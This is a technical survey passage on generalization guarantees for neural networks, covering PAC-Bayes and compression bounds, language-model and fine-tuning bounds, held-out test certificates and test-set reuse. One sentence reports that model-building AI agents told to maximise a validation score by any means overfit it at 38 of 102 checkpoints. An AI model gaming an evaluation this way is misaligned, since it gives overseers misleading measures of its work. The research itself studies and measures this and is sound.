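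½ · ( ln(v₀/v₁) + (m₁ − m₀)²/v₀ + v₁/v₀ − 1 )

to the divergence. Suppose the prior has a standard deviation of 0.1 and training moves the weight by 0.1. The cost is 0.5 nats if the posterior has the same standard deviation, but 2.3 nats if the network works only when the weight is accurate to about 0.01. A weight that does not matter can keep its prior distribution and costs nothing. So a network with a million weights can have a small divergence if it needs precise values for only a few of them.

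Researchers usually report a tighter version of the bound:

kl(training error ‖ test error) ≤ (KL + ln(2√n/δ)) / n

Here kl(q‖p) = q·ln(q/p) + (1 − q)·ln((1 − q)/(1 − p)), and the bound is the largest test error that satisfies the inequality. This bound helps most when the training error is small. With a training error of zero and a divergence of 500 nats, the bound in the example is 1.0% instead of 7.1%.

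### Minimising the bound by gradient descent

In 2001, Langford and Caruana computed a bound of this kind for neural networks with two hidden units. *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks* (Dziugaite and Roy, 2017) extended the idea to networks with up to 2.4 million weights. The task was to distinguish the MNIST digits 0 to 4 from the digits 5 to 9, using 55,000 training images.

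1. Draw random starting weights and train the network with SGD for 20 passes over the data.
2. Centre the prior on the random starting weights, which do not depend on the data, and give every weight the same variance. The variance comes from a fixed list, and a union bound over the list allows them to pick it after training.
3. Centre the posterior on the trained weights and give each weight its own variance.
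4. Run 200,000 steps of gradient descent on the sum of the noisy network's training loss and the complexity term. Each step draws fresh noise and adjusts both the weights and the variances.
5. Estimate the posterior's training error from 150,000 networks drawn from it, and put this into the tighter version of the bound.

| Hidden layers | Weights | Test error after SGD | Test error of the noisy network | KL in nats | Bound |
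|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One of 600 units | 471,000 | 1.8% | 3.4% | 5,144 | 16.1% |
| Two of 600 units | 832,000 | 1.6% | 3.3% | 6,534 | 18.6% |
| Two of 1,200 units | 2,384,000 | 1.5% | 3.5% | 8,558 | 22.3% |
| One of 600 units, random labels | 472,000 | 50.8% | 50.3% | 201,131 | over 100% |

The bounds are about five to six times the true error of the noisy network, but well below the 50% error of random guessing. Using five times as many weights raised the bound by only six percentage points. When the same architecture was trained on the same number of images with random labels, the divergence was 39 times larger and the bound was vacuous, as it should be.

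The optimisation accepts a higher training error in exchange for a smaller complexity term in the bound. In the first row, the training error was 0.1% after SGD and rose to 2.8% as the posterior spread out. The posterior can spread out without raising the error much only if many nearby weight settings classify almost as well, so the bound is tighter for solutions in wide regions of good solutions than for isolated ones. Dziugaite and Roy suspect that SGD finds good networks only inside such regions, but their experiment does not show why SGD would find these regions.

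The guarantee covers the noisy network, which made about twice as many mistakes as the SGD network that an engineer would use. A guarantee for the SGD network needs a further argument.

### Priors learned from data

Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues trained networks to minimise the bound directly, starting from the prior. With a prior centred on random weights, a small convolutional network on MNIST reached a bound of 21.7% and a test error of 5.1%, compared with a test error of 0.9% for ordinary training of the same architecture. The divergence between the posterior and the prior dominates the training objective and keeps the posterior close to its random starting point. Greatly reducing the weight of the divergence lowered the test error to 3.1% but raised the bound to 28.2%. Minimising the bound is therefore a different aim from minimising the test error, and with a random prior the difference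 is large.

A better prior is closer to the posterior that training produces. The prior may depend on data as long as the bound is computed on different examples. Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues set the centre of the prior by ordinary training on at least half of the training images. They then trained the posterior on all the images and computed the bound on those not used for the prior.

| Network and dataset | Prior | Bound | Test error of the noisy network | Test error, ordinary training |
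|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 layers, MNIST | Random weights | 21.7% | 5.1% | 0.9% |
| 4 layers, MNIST | Trained on 50% of the images | 1.6% | 1.0% | 0.9% |
| 15 layers, CIFAR-10 | Trained on 50% of the images | 19.5% | 16.9% | 14.1% |
| 15 layers, CIFAR-10 | Trained on 70% of the images | 16.7% | 14.8% | 14.1% |

These bounds are remarkably tight for a network with about 13 million weights, but the posterior hardly moved from the prior. On CIFAR-10, the centre of the prior trained on 70% of the images already had a test error of 14.9%, and training on the bound lowered it to 14.8%. The divergence was only about 0.0003 nats per example, so the bound amounts to testing the prior on images not used to train it. Each example can train the prior or count towards n, but not both, so training the prior on 70% of the images left only 15,000 for the bound.

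The method still has an advantage over a plain split of the data, because the posterior trains on all the examples and the bound can guide the choice of settings. In more than 600 runs on a tenth of the MNIST training images, with different learning rates, dropout rates and prior variances, the bound and the noisy network's test error rose and fell together. Searching over settings loosens the bound only slightly. By the union bound, trying 42 million settings would add less than 0.0006 to the right-hand side of the tighter inequality when n is 30,000.

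### Networks with short descriptions

The posterior can put all its probability on one network h, if the prior probability P(h) is above zero. The divergence is then ln(1/P(h)), as in Wilson's version of the union bound. For a network with a b-bit description, this equals b·ln 2, or about 0.69 nats per bit. A training method that ends at a network with a short description therefore lowers the complexity term.

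Deep networks tolerate a lot of compression. In 2019, Wenda Zhou, Victor Veitch and colleagues published bounds for networks that they had pruned after training by setting most weights to zero. Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2022), in *PAC-Bayes Compression Bounds So Tight That They Can Explain Generalization*, build the compression into training:

1. Train the network only along a small number of directions in the space of weights, so that a short list of coordinates determines all the weights.
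2. Round the coordinates to a few shared values, and train further with the rounded values.
3. Measure the training error of the rounded network, count the bits in its description, and evaluate the bound.

The million-weight network from the first worked example, with 50,000 training examples and 8 bits per weight, had a complexity term of about 7.4. If 1,000 coordinates of 4 bits each determine all its weights, the description takes 4,000 bits and the term falls to 0.17. Lotfi and colleagues also replace the random starting weights with weights trained on another dataset. The prior then favours networks close to the pretrained one, so a small adjustment has a short description.

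Zhang and Louis split these bounds into training error and divergence to see which made them tight. The rounded networks made many training errors, although ordinary networks of this kind reach almost zero. As the training set grew, the rounded network's training error rose towards its test error, while the divergence stayed almost flat on both MNIST and CIFAR-10. Much of the bound's value therefore came from the error caused by compression, and Zhang and Louis conclude that the bound reflects the quality of the compression scheme more than the reason the original network generalizes.

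The flat divergence is expected, because the engineer chooses the number of coordinates and the bits for each one. Their product is a bit budget, and a network that fits it has about the same divergence whether the task is easy or hard. This is a strong criticism of the bound as an explanation, but it does not affect the guarantee. With a constant divergence, the complexity term still falls as 1/√n, and the compressed network's error is still below the bound.

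Zhang and Louis compare this with a PAC-Bayes bound from Valle-Pérez and Louis that does depend on the data. Its prior is over functions instead of weights. If p is the probability that a network with random weights fits the whole training set, the divergence is ln(1/p). Hard tasks and wrong labels make p smaller. On two-class versions of MNIST, FashionMNIST and CIFAR-10, this bound was close to the test error, ranked the datasets correctly and reproduced how quickly the error fell on each. However, p depends only on the architecture, the distribution of random weights and the data. Changing the optimiser or learning rate therefore cannot lower the bound, and on this point the argument against class-based bounds applies here too. Zhang and Louis estimate p with a Gaussian process, which approximates an infinitely wide network and leaves out any benefit a real network gets from learning new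 features.

### Language models

A language model predicts the next token, which is a word or part of a word, and its loss is the cross-entropy on the token that came next. Two features of this setting make a standard bound hard to apply. First, the loss has no upper limit, though mixing a small share of uniform guessing into every prediction gives it one. Second, the tokens in a document depend on each other, so a theorem for independent examples would have to count each document as one example.

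According to Lamb, Torr and Rudner (2026), in *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges*, Lotfi and colleagues first shortened the description of a language model by training a low-rank update to its weights within a random subspace. They later used structured matrices and rounded the weights after training. Their 2024 work also supplied a bound that counts tokens, which Finzi and colleagues tightened in 2025. Qiu, Finzi and colleagues (2026), in *Requential Coding*, restate it as

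test loss ≤ training loss + C·ln V + (Σ + √2)·√C

V is the number of different tokens, and Σ depends on how much the losses vary. C is the model's description length in nats divided by the number of training tokens, plus a negligible confidence term.

Finzi and colleagues described each weight with 4 bits. They studied "compute-optimal" models, which are trained on about 20 tokens per weight, so C is 4·ln 2/20, or 0.139, for a model of any size. With a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, the terms C·ln V and √2·√C add 1.5 and 0.5 nats to the training loss. A model that guesses uniformly has a loss of 10.8 nats, so the bound can be far from vacuous. But the 2.0 nats remain however large the model becomes, because the description and the training data both grow in proportion to the number of weights.

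### Describing a model by how it learned

Qiu and colleagues encode the training run instead of the weights. An older method, prequential coding, does this by sending the training data, which the receiver uses to repeat the training. The code is long because it must specify every token, including the unpredictable parts of the text. Requential coding sends only enough information to train an equally useful model, called the student.

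1. The sender and receiver start with identical copies of the student and the same random seed.
2. At each step, the student generates a numbered series of candidate batches of text. Both sides can produce the same series from the seed.
3. A teacher, which is a second network trained on real text, helps the sender choose a candidate. The selection rule makes the chosen batch a random draw from the teacher's distribution. The sender transmits only the number of the candidate.
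4. Both sides train their copy of the student on that batch.

The length of each message in bits is roughly the divergence of the teacher from the student. Suppose a text has only two symbols, and the student gives each a probability of 0.5. Sending one particular symbol takes 1 bit. If the teacher also gives each a probability of 0.5, any symbol the student generates will do, and the message takes close to zero bits. If the teacher gives one symbol a probability of 0.9, the message takes about 0.53 bits. The code therefore grows only when the teacher's predictions differ from the student's, and its length does not depend directly on the number of weights.

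The search for the right candidate grows exponentially with the divergence, so nobody could transmit a large model this way in practice. However, the bound requires only that the code exists. To measure the code's length, Qiu and colleagues train the student on samples from the teacher and add up the divergences. This takes about 2.3 times the computation of ordinary training.

They first tested models with about 100 million weights on 2 billion tokens of text or images. The description took 10 to 100 times fewer bits per token than with prequential coding, and less than 4 bits per weight. They shortened it further, without making the student worse, by having the student learn from a running average of the teacher's recent weights, and by occasionally restarting the teacher from the student and retraining it until its loss recovered.

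As the number of weights grew about a hundredfold, the code needed to reach a given loss became shorter. On OpenWebText, a collection of web pages that Qiu and colleagues split into single characters, their bound fell from 1.51 to 1.38 nats as models grew from 1.7 million to 247 million weights, with the training data fixed at 2 billion tokens. For compute-optimal models, bits per weight fell steadily with size, so C fell too. At 247 million weights on OpenWebText, the certified gap between test and training loss was 0.26 nats. Their bound was tighter than one based on a hypothetical 4-bit rounding with no loss of accuracy. If the trend continues, the certified gap shrinks towards zero as models grow, which could not be shown using a code with a fixed number of bits per weight.

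This deals with several objections to earlier bounds. The code does not depend on rounding, so compression error no longer makes up most of the bound's value, and it needs no separate examples to train a prior. The code is also longer when there is more to learn. Models trained on random strings or endlessly repeated ones had short descriptions, those trained on images had longer ones, and those trained on text had the longest. When Qiu and colleagues trained a model repeatedly on the same 100 million tokens, the training loss kept falling but the complexity terms rose faster, and the bound was lowest after about one pass. An engineer can therefore use a bound of this kind to decide when to stop training.

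The bound applies to the student, with a little uniform guessing mixed into its predictions, not to the teacher. An engineer can deploy the student, but a model already trained in the usual way has to be distilled into a student, and only that student gets the guarantee. The student's description also never gets shorter during training, even if the student forgets what it learned from an early message.

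The theorem bounds only the model's expected loss when each next token is redrawn given the text before it in the training data. A guarantee for completely new documents would need another step.

### Small updates to a pretrained model

A prior can take the pretrained model for granted, so that the bound charges only for what fine-tuning changes. Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, apply this to models that learn from automatically checked answers, such as solutions to mathematics problems or programs that must pass tests. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the code for the update takes b bits, and the model answers each of n training prompts s times, then with probability at least 1 − δ

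expected reward ≥ training reward − (1 + 1/√s) · √( (b·ln 2 + 2·ln b + ln(2/δ)) / (2n) )

The model's answers are random, which the usual compression argument does not allow. Zhu and colleagues get around this by drawing the random numbers for every token in advance. The prompt and these numbers together determine the answer, so both can count as data.

Their method first trains a teacher with many adjustable weights by reinforcement learning. A student then learns from the teacher while adjusting only a handful of numbers, which determine all the changes to the pretrained weights, and the last step rounds those numbers. The bound depends on the length of the student's description, not on the size of the teacher used in the search.

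With 10,000 prompts, 100 answers to each and a 200-bit update, the penalty is about 0.10 at 95% confidence. The students' updates were on average 14,796 times more compressible than the teachers'. An update that many times longer than 200 bits would raise the penalty to about 11, which makes the bound vacuous for a reward of at most 1. The students kept between 84% and 97% of the teachers' performance. Across mathematics, programming, general knowledge and database queries, the guaranteed accuracy was 9% to 51% above the accuracy of the original model, and within 6% to 11% of the accuracy measured after fine-tuning. Changing the training method turned a vacuous bound into an informative one without additional prompts.

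Lamb and colleagues study judges, language models that decide whether another model's answer is safe. They adapt an existing safety model with a very small update and use the same labelled examples for training and for the bound. For a 32-layer model, their smallest update has one 2-bit number per layer, or 64 bits in total. Standard rounding also stores a 16-bit scale for each layer, which adds 512 bits. Sharing one scale between all the layers cuts the update's description from 576 bits to 80.

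If the judge makes mistakes on 10% of 3,000 labelled examples, the formula that Lamb and colleagues use bounds its error at about 32% with the 576-bit description and about 18% with the 80-bit description. In their experiments with five safety models and four benchmarks, the shared scale gave the tightest bound every time. The size of the original model mattered less than the complexity of the update. The guarantee covers the judge that the developers deploy, because the posterior is a single network with no random weights.

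Both results require the pretrained model to be independent of the examples used to compute the bound. If some of the benchmark questions were in its pretraining data, the prior depends on those questions and the theorem does not apply. The judge's guarantee also stops holding if the developers change the monitored model, its system prompt or the kind of prompts it receives.

### Different implementations, same behaviour

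Deployed language models also round the values that pass through the network and the cache of earlier tokens. The weights alone therefore don't determine a model's behaviour, and deployments with different weights can behave the same. In *Behavioral Capacity Certificates for Quantized Language Models*, Eamaz and Soltanalian (2026) argue that the complexity in a bound should depend on the behaviour. They add up the prior probabilities of all the implementations that have the same loss on every input, and use minus the logarithm of the total as the complexity. If N of 2 to the power B equally likely implementations behave identically, the complexity is B − log₂N bits instead of B.

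One small test covered every 3-by-3 weight matrix with entries −1, 0 and 1, each at two levels of rounding for the other values. Specifying one of these 39,366 implementations takes 15.3 bits, but specifying the behaviour examined takes only 11.9, because ten implementations produce it.

Nobody can list all the implementations of a full language model, so Eamaz and Soltanalian look for groups of implementations that agree on the training examples, then check that they also agree on fresh ones. If 1,000 fresh examples show no disagreement, the check adds about 0.3 percentage points to the bound at 95% confidence. Grouping helps only if it lowers the bound by more than that. Eamaz and Soltanalian report non-vacuous bounds for complete models in the rounded form that developers would deploy, and these were tighter than bounds from compressing the weights.

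## What can be certified about a trained network in practice

The simplest certificate for a trained network comes from testing it on labelled examples that training never used. By then the network is a single fixed function, so Hoeffding's inequality applies to it directly, without a hypothesis class or a union bound. If there are m of these held-out examples, then with probability at least 1 − δ

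test error ≤ held-out error + √( ln(1/δ) / (2m) )

where the held-out error is the share of the m examples that the network gets wrong. For 10,000 examples and 95% confidence, the last term is 1.2 percentage points. It is the same for every architecture, number of weights and optimiser, because none of them appears in the formula. Counting the possible networks gave 1,490 points for a network with a million weights.

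Hoeffding's inequality allows for an error rate near 50%, so its bound is looser than necessary for accurate networks. The number of mistakes on m examples follows a binomial distribution, and the binomial tail bound is the largest error rate at which the probability of making at most the observed number of mistakes is at least δ. *How Tight Can PAC-Bayes be in the Small Data Regime?* (Foong, Bruinsma and colleagues, 2021) describes this as the tight bound when each answer is either right or wrong. The Chernoff bound approximates it by requiring kl(held-out error ‖ test error) to be at most ln(1/δ)/m, where kl is the function from the tighter PAC-Bayes bound. The table gives the three bounds at 95% confidence.

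| Mistakes on 10,000 examples | Hoeffding | Chernoff | Binomial tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.22% | 0.03% | 0.03% |
| 50 | 1.72% | 0.69% | 0.63% |
| 500 | 6.22% | 5.55% | 5.37% |

### When labelled data are scarce

Holding out 10,000 of 1.3 million ImageNet images barely affects the trained network, but holding out half of 30 medical scans would probably make a network trained on the rest much worse. PAC-Bayes bounds are attractive when data is this scarce, because the same examples can train the posterior and count towards the bound.

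Foong and colleagues tested whether PAC-Bayes can give tighter bounds than a held-out set when about 30 to 60 examples are available. They used artificial tasks with one input coordinate and two classes. For each type of bound, they trained a neural network on 80,000 tasks to turn a small dataset into a classifier with the lowest possible bound. They then averaged the bounds over 1,024 new tasks, at 90% confidence.

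The best PAC-Bayes bounds were slightly tighter than the Chernoff bound on held-out examples. The binomial tail bound was tighter still, with 40% of the examples used for training and 60% for testing. With 30 examples, that leaves 18 for testing. If the classifier gets one of them wrong, the binomial tail bound on its error rate is 20% and the Chernoff bound is 24%.

Foong and colleagues prove that a broad family of PAC-Bayes bounds cannot, on average, be tighter than a certain formula, which becomes the Chernoff bound when the posterior equals the prior. These bounds therefore start out looser than the binomial tail, and learning from more data has to make up the difference. The usual PAC-Bayes bound also contains the extra term ln(2√n)/n. For 30 examples this term is 0.080, about as large as the 0.077 that the confidence level adds, but for 10,000 examples it is only 0.0005.

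The classifier with the tightest certificate was not the most accurate. At the 40% split, the classifier trained for the held-out bound had roughly twice the true error of the PAC-Bayes classifier. Someone with 30 examples may reasonably prefer a more accurate classifier with a slightly weaker guarantee.

### Using the test set more than once

The held-out bound requires that nobody used the test set to choose the network. Suppose an engineer tests 30 networks on the same 10,000 examples and reports the lowest error. If every network had a true error of 5% and they made their mistakes independently, the reported error would be about 0.4 percentage points too low. Real networks tend to fail on the same examples, which reduces the effect.

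A union bound restores the guarantee if the engineer lists the candidates before seeing any test results. For N candidates, ln(1/δ) becomes ln(N/δ), so even a trillion candidates raise the margin only from 1.2 to 3.9 points. Kawaguchi, Kaelbling and Bengio (2017), in *Generalization in Deep Learning*, use a similar bound to suggest why deep learning works in practice. Engineers search for a network with a low validation error (the error on held-out data that guides the search), and such a network provably generalizes, whatever its Rademacher complexity. Their formula is looser in the worst case, giving 7.9 points for a trillion candidates at 90% confidence. (The 6.94 points they print is the value for a billion.) The margin falls to about 0.6 points if mistakes are rare for every candidate.

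The list of candidate networks is harder to define when each test result influences what the engineer tries next, because it must then include every network the search could have reached under any possible test results.

One solution is to limit the feedback a model search receives from each test. Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026), in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, studied AI agents that design and train models. After each submission, the agent learned only whether the new model beat the best one so far. The agent could make up to 50 submissions, and the search stopped after seven improvements. The first submission always counts as an improvement, so the other six can fall among the remaining 49 in about 14 million ways. Each of these records leads to one model, so a union bound over the records covers all of these models. With 5,000 test examples and 95% confidence, the margin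 of error is 2.4 points for the first model and 4.7 for the seventh. Agents given only yes-or-no answers did at least as well as agents that saw the full scores.

*Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (2026) applies the same idea to agents that modify themselves. The agent sees only the decision on each proposed change, and the method divides the allowed failure probability across all possible histories of decisions. Richer feedback makes a test set wear out faster. *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (2026) considers leaderboards that score submissions on several criteria. If the number of criteria is fixed, the test set needs to grow only with the logarithm of the number of submissions, k. If the number of criteria grows even as slowly as log k, the test set may have to grow as √k. Ignoring constants, 10,000 submissions would then need 100 times as many examples as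 one submission.

In experiments, tuning on the test set does much less damage than the worst case allows. Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026), in *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, trained 36,000 models on two image tasks and three language tasks. In each run they drew 30 random combinations of settings such as learning rate and weight decay, then picked the best model once by validation accuracy and once by test accuracy. Picking by test accuracy inflated the result on all five tasks, but usually by less than the variation between random splits of the data. Picking every architecture's settings on the test set barely changed the ranking of architectures, but comparing one architecture tuned on the test set with another tuned on validation data was unfair.

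These were random searches with a small budget. Searches that try to exploit the test set overfit more. When Bertran and colleagues gave their agents access to the validation data and told them to maximise the validation score by any means, validation scores were more than 10% better than scores on fresh data at 38 of 102 checkpoints.

### When new inputs come from elsewhere

A held-out test set certifies performance only on the distribution that produced it. Recht and colleagues collected new test images for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, following the original procedures as closely as they could. According to Fregonara and colleagues, accuracy fell by 3% to 15% on CIFAR-10 and by 11% to 14% on ImageNet, mainly because the distribution had shifted, not because the old test sets had been reused for years. The ranking of the models stayed the same on the new images.

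The margin from 50,000 validation images, the size of the ImageNet validation set, is about 0.5 points at 95% confidence. The drop on the new images was more than twenty times larger. Neither this margin nor a bound computed from training data protects against such a drop. Labelling a small sample of the new inputs addresses this, and a thousand examples give a margin of 3.9 points.

### Certifying a network left as trained

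PAC-Bayes and compression bounds usually certify a noisy or compressed version of a network. Three recent methods instead certify the network that would be deployed, and are designed to need few or no held-out labels.

Than and Phan (2025), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks without any modification*, divide the input space into 200 regions and count the training examples in each. Their bound is the training error plus an allowance that depends on these counts, the number of regions and the confidence level. The allowance shrinks if the examples are spread evenly over the regions. More regions make an even spread easier but leave fewer examples in each, which increases another part of the allowance.

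The bound was applied to 30 networks trained on ImageNet. For a ResNet-50 with a training error of 13.1% and a test error of 23.9%, the result depended on how the regions were drawn.

| How the regions are chosen | Bound at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| Random centres among the raw images | 49.8% |
| Random centres among the features of a small pretrained network | 45.1% |
| Centres fitted to the ImageNet validation images | 39.6% |

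The bound is valid only if the regions do not depend on the training set, so the tightest version needs held-out images, though not their labels. With labels, the same 50,000 validation images would give an error bound of about 24.4% for this network, using Hoeffding's inequality.

With random centres, the allowance was 36.7 points for all 30 networks, because it does not depend on the network. Training can therefore lower this bound only by lowering the training error, a limitation that critics also point out in Rademacher bounds. The bound ranks networks by training error alone, so a network with a higher test error can get a lower bound. A vision transformer with a test error of 20.3% got a bound of 40.1%, while a RegNet (a convolutional network) with a test error of 11.8% got 42.2%.

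The method needs a lot of data. Than and Phan report that the bound is vacuous below roughly 10,000 examples. *Bound to Disagree* (Bazinet, Zantedeschi and Germain, 2026) reports a value of 90.6% for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, about the error of random guessing among ten classes. A norm-based bound for the same network was about 4·10²¹%.

Bazinet and colleagues certify a network through a surrogate, a second model that is easier to bound. The network can be wrong only if the surrogate is wrong or the two disagree, so

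test error of the network ≤ test error of the surrogate + rate of disagreement

Measuring how often the network and its surrogate disagree takes new inputs but no labels, and the binomial tail bound turns the measured rate into a guarantee. The surrogate can come from any method that gives a tight bound on its error. For a ResNet-18 with a test error of 5.8% on CIFAR-10, a compressed surrogate gave an error bound of 35.1% and a PAC-Bayes surrogate gave 28.1%.

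The tightest result, 17.4%, came from training the surrogate on a random subset of the training data and testing it on the rest, so the surrogate's certificate was an ordinary held-out bound. This required no labels beyond the training set, because the deployed network could still train on the examples used to test the surrogate.

The same inequality can also bound how much the error rises when an engineer replaces one model with another. Bazinet and colleagues rounded the weights of two language models that classify product reviews. For the best 4-bit versions, they could guarantee that the error rose by no more than about two percentage points, even though they had no useful bound on the error of either version itself.

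*Escaping Parameter Space* (Göring, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses the network's last hidden layer to build the surrogate. The certificate is the sum of three measured rates.

1. *Error of a neighbour vote.* They split the training data into five parts, called folds, and train five extra networks, each without one fold. For every image in the missing fold, they find the training images with the most similar activations in the extra network's last hidden layer, and let these neighbours vote on the label. The first term is how often the vote is wrong.
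2. *Disagreement between the vote and the network.* The second term is how often the vote differs from the extra network's own answer on the same held-out images.
3. *Stability.* The third term is how often the extra network and the final network give different answers on new, unlabelled inputs. These were the images of the standard test set, without their labels.

The final network can be wrong only if at least one of these three things happens, so the sum of their measured rates, each with an allowance for sampling error, bounds the test error. For a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10, the measured rates were 5.7%, 1.8% and 1.2%, and the bound was 12.4%, 8.0 points above the test error. For a ResNet-18, the bound was 13.0% and the test error 4.7%, a gap of 8.3 points, although the paper's abstract gives the gap for this network as 8.0 points.

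These bounds are tight for unmodified networks, but they come from held-out data. The guarantee does not need the second fold-based term. The labels of the missing fold are available, so one could measure the extra network's error on that fold directly, and this error is at most the sum of the first two rates. The neighbour vote makes the bound looser but gives information about the network.

The next table compares the methods with Hoeffding's inequality on 10,000 labelled held-out examples, at the confidence level each paper used (99% for the surrogate and 95% for the others).

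| Method | Network and dataset | Test error | Bound | Held-out bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regions, random centres | ResNet-50, ImageNet | 23.9% | 49.8% | 25.1% |
| Surrogate | ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 5.8% | 17.4% | 7.4% |
| Neighbour vote | ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 4.7% | 13.0% | 5.9% |
| Neighbour vote | ResNet-50, CIFAR-10 | 4.3% | 12.4% | 5.5% |

The held-out bound is the tightest in every case, by a wide margin. The other methods make sense when labelling is expensive but unlabelled inputs are easy to get, or when every labelled example is needed for training.

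### Guarantees, choices and advice

Kawaguchi and colleagues explain why a correct bound can be of little use to an engineer. A theorem in learning theory usually covers an unspecified distribution and a random dataset drawn from it. An engineer has one distribution, one dataset and one trained network, and these determine the test error regardless of the hypothesis class the network came from. The theorem shows that low complexity implies a small generalization gap, but not that high complexity implies a large one, so a network with a vacuous bound may still generalize well. Worst-case results show that a bound is tight for some distribution, which need not be the engineer's.

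Their three practical roles for the theory (guaranteeing the test error, guaranteeing the gap and guiding the choice of model) call for different tools.

A held-out test set is the first choice for a guarantee on a trained network's performance when there are enough labels. PAC-Bayes bounds become competitive when there are only a few dozen labelled examples, and surrogates help when only unlabelled inputs are available.

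Choosing between two models often takes less evidence than certifying either. Suppose both models are tested on the same 10,000 examples, and on 200 of them exactly one model is right. If the first model is right on 120 of these and the second on 80, their error rates differ by only 0.4 points, far less than the margin of 1.2 points. Yet if the models were equally good, a split at least this uneven would happen only about 0.6% of the time. A single validation set can mislead when there are many settings to choose from and data are limited. In *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (2025), repeating five-fold cross-validation five times greatly reduced this problem compared with using a single held-out set. Five-fold cross-validation splits the data into five parts and uses each in turn for validation while training on the rest.

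Quantities from the theory have a weaker record here. Than and Phan propose a measure that multiplies the network's error in each region by the square root of that region's share of the data and sums the results. Across six ImageNet networks, its correlation with the test error was 0.986. But they computed it from errors on the labelled validation set, so it is close to a reweighted version of the test error. In their table, it is between 10 and 12 times the test error for every network. An engineer who has those labels can compare the networks' errors directly.

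A held-out test set helps least with deciding what to change, because it gives a single number and no reason for it. A measured learning curve can estimate the benefit of more data, and the stability and norm-based bounds suggested changes such as shorter training or penalties on the weights. The three terms of Göring and colleagues are more specific because they distinguish between poor features, a poor final layer and unstable training. When they widened a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with some wrong labels, the test error rose to a peak and then fell. The error of the neighbour vote fell steadily, and only the disagreement between the vote and the network peaked. This suggests that the features were already good and that the final layer failed to use them.

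They also tested whether good features cause good generalization. In networks trained on SVHN, they added a penalty that pushed apart the activations of images from the same class. The networks still classified nearly all the training images correctly, but their test accuracy fell towards chance as the neighbour vote got worse. The penalty could have harmed the networks in other ways, so this is suggestive evidence that good features cause good generalization.

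For a small vision transformer trained from scratch on CIFAR-100, all three terms were large (43.7%, 20.2% and 35.4%), giving a bound of 99.3%. This suggests that the features and the training contributed to the high bound, as well as the final layer. When Göring and colleagues instead used features from a larger, pretrained vision transformer and classified by a vote among neighbours, the certified error was 30.5%.
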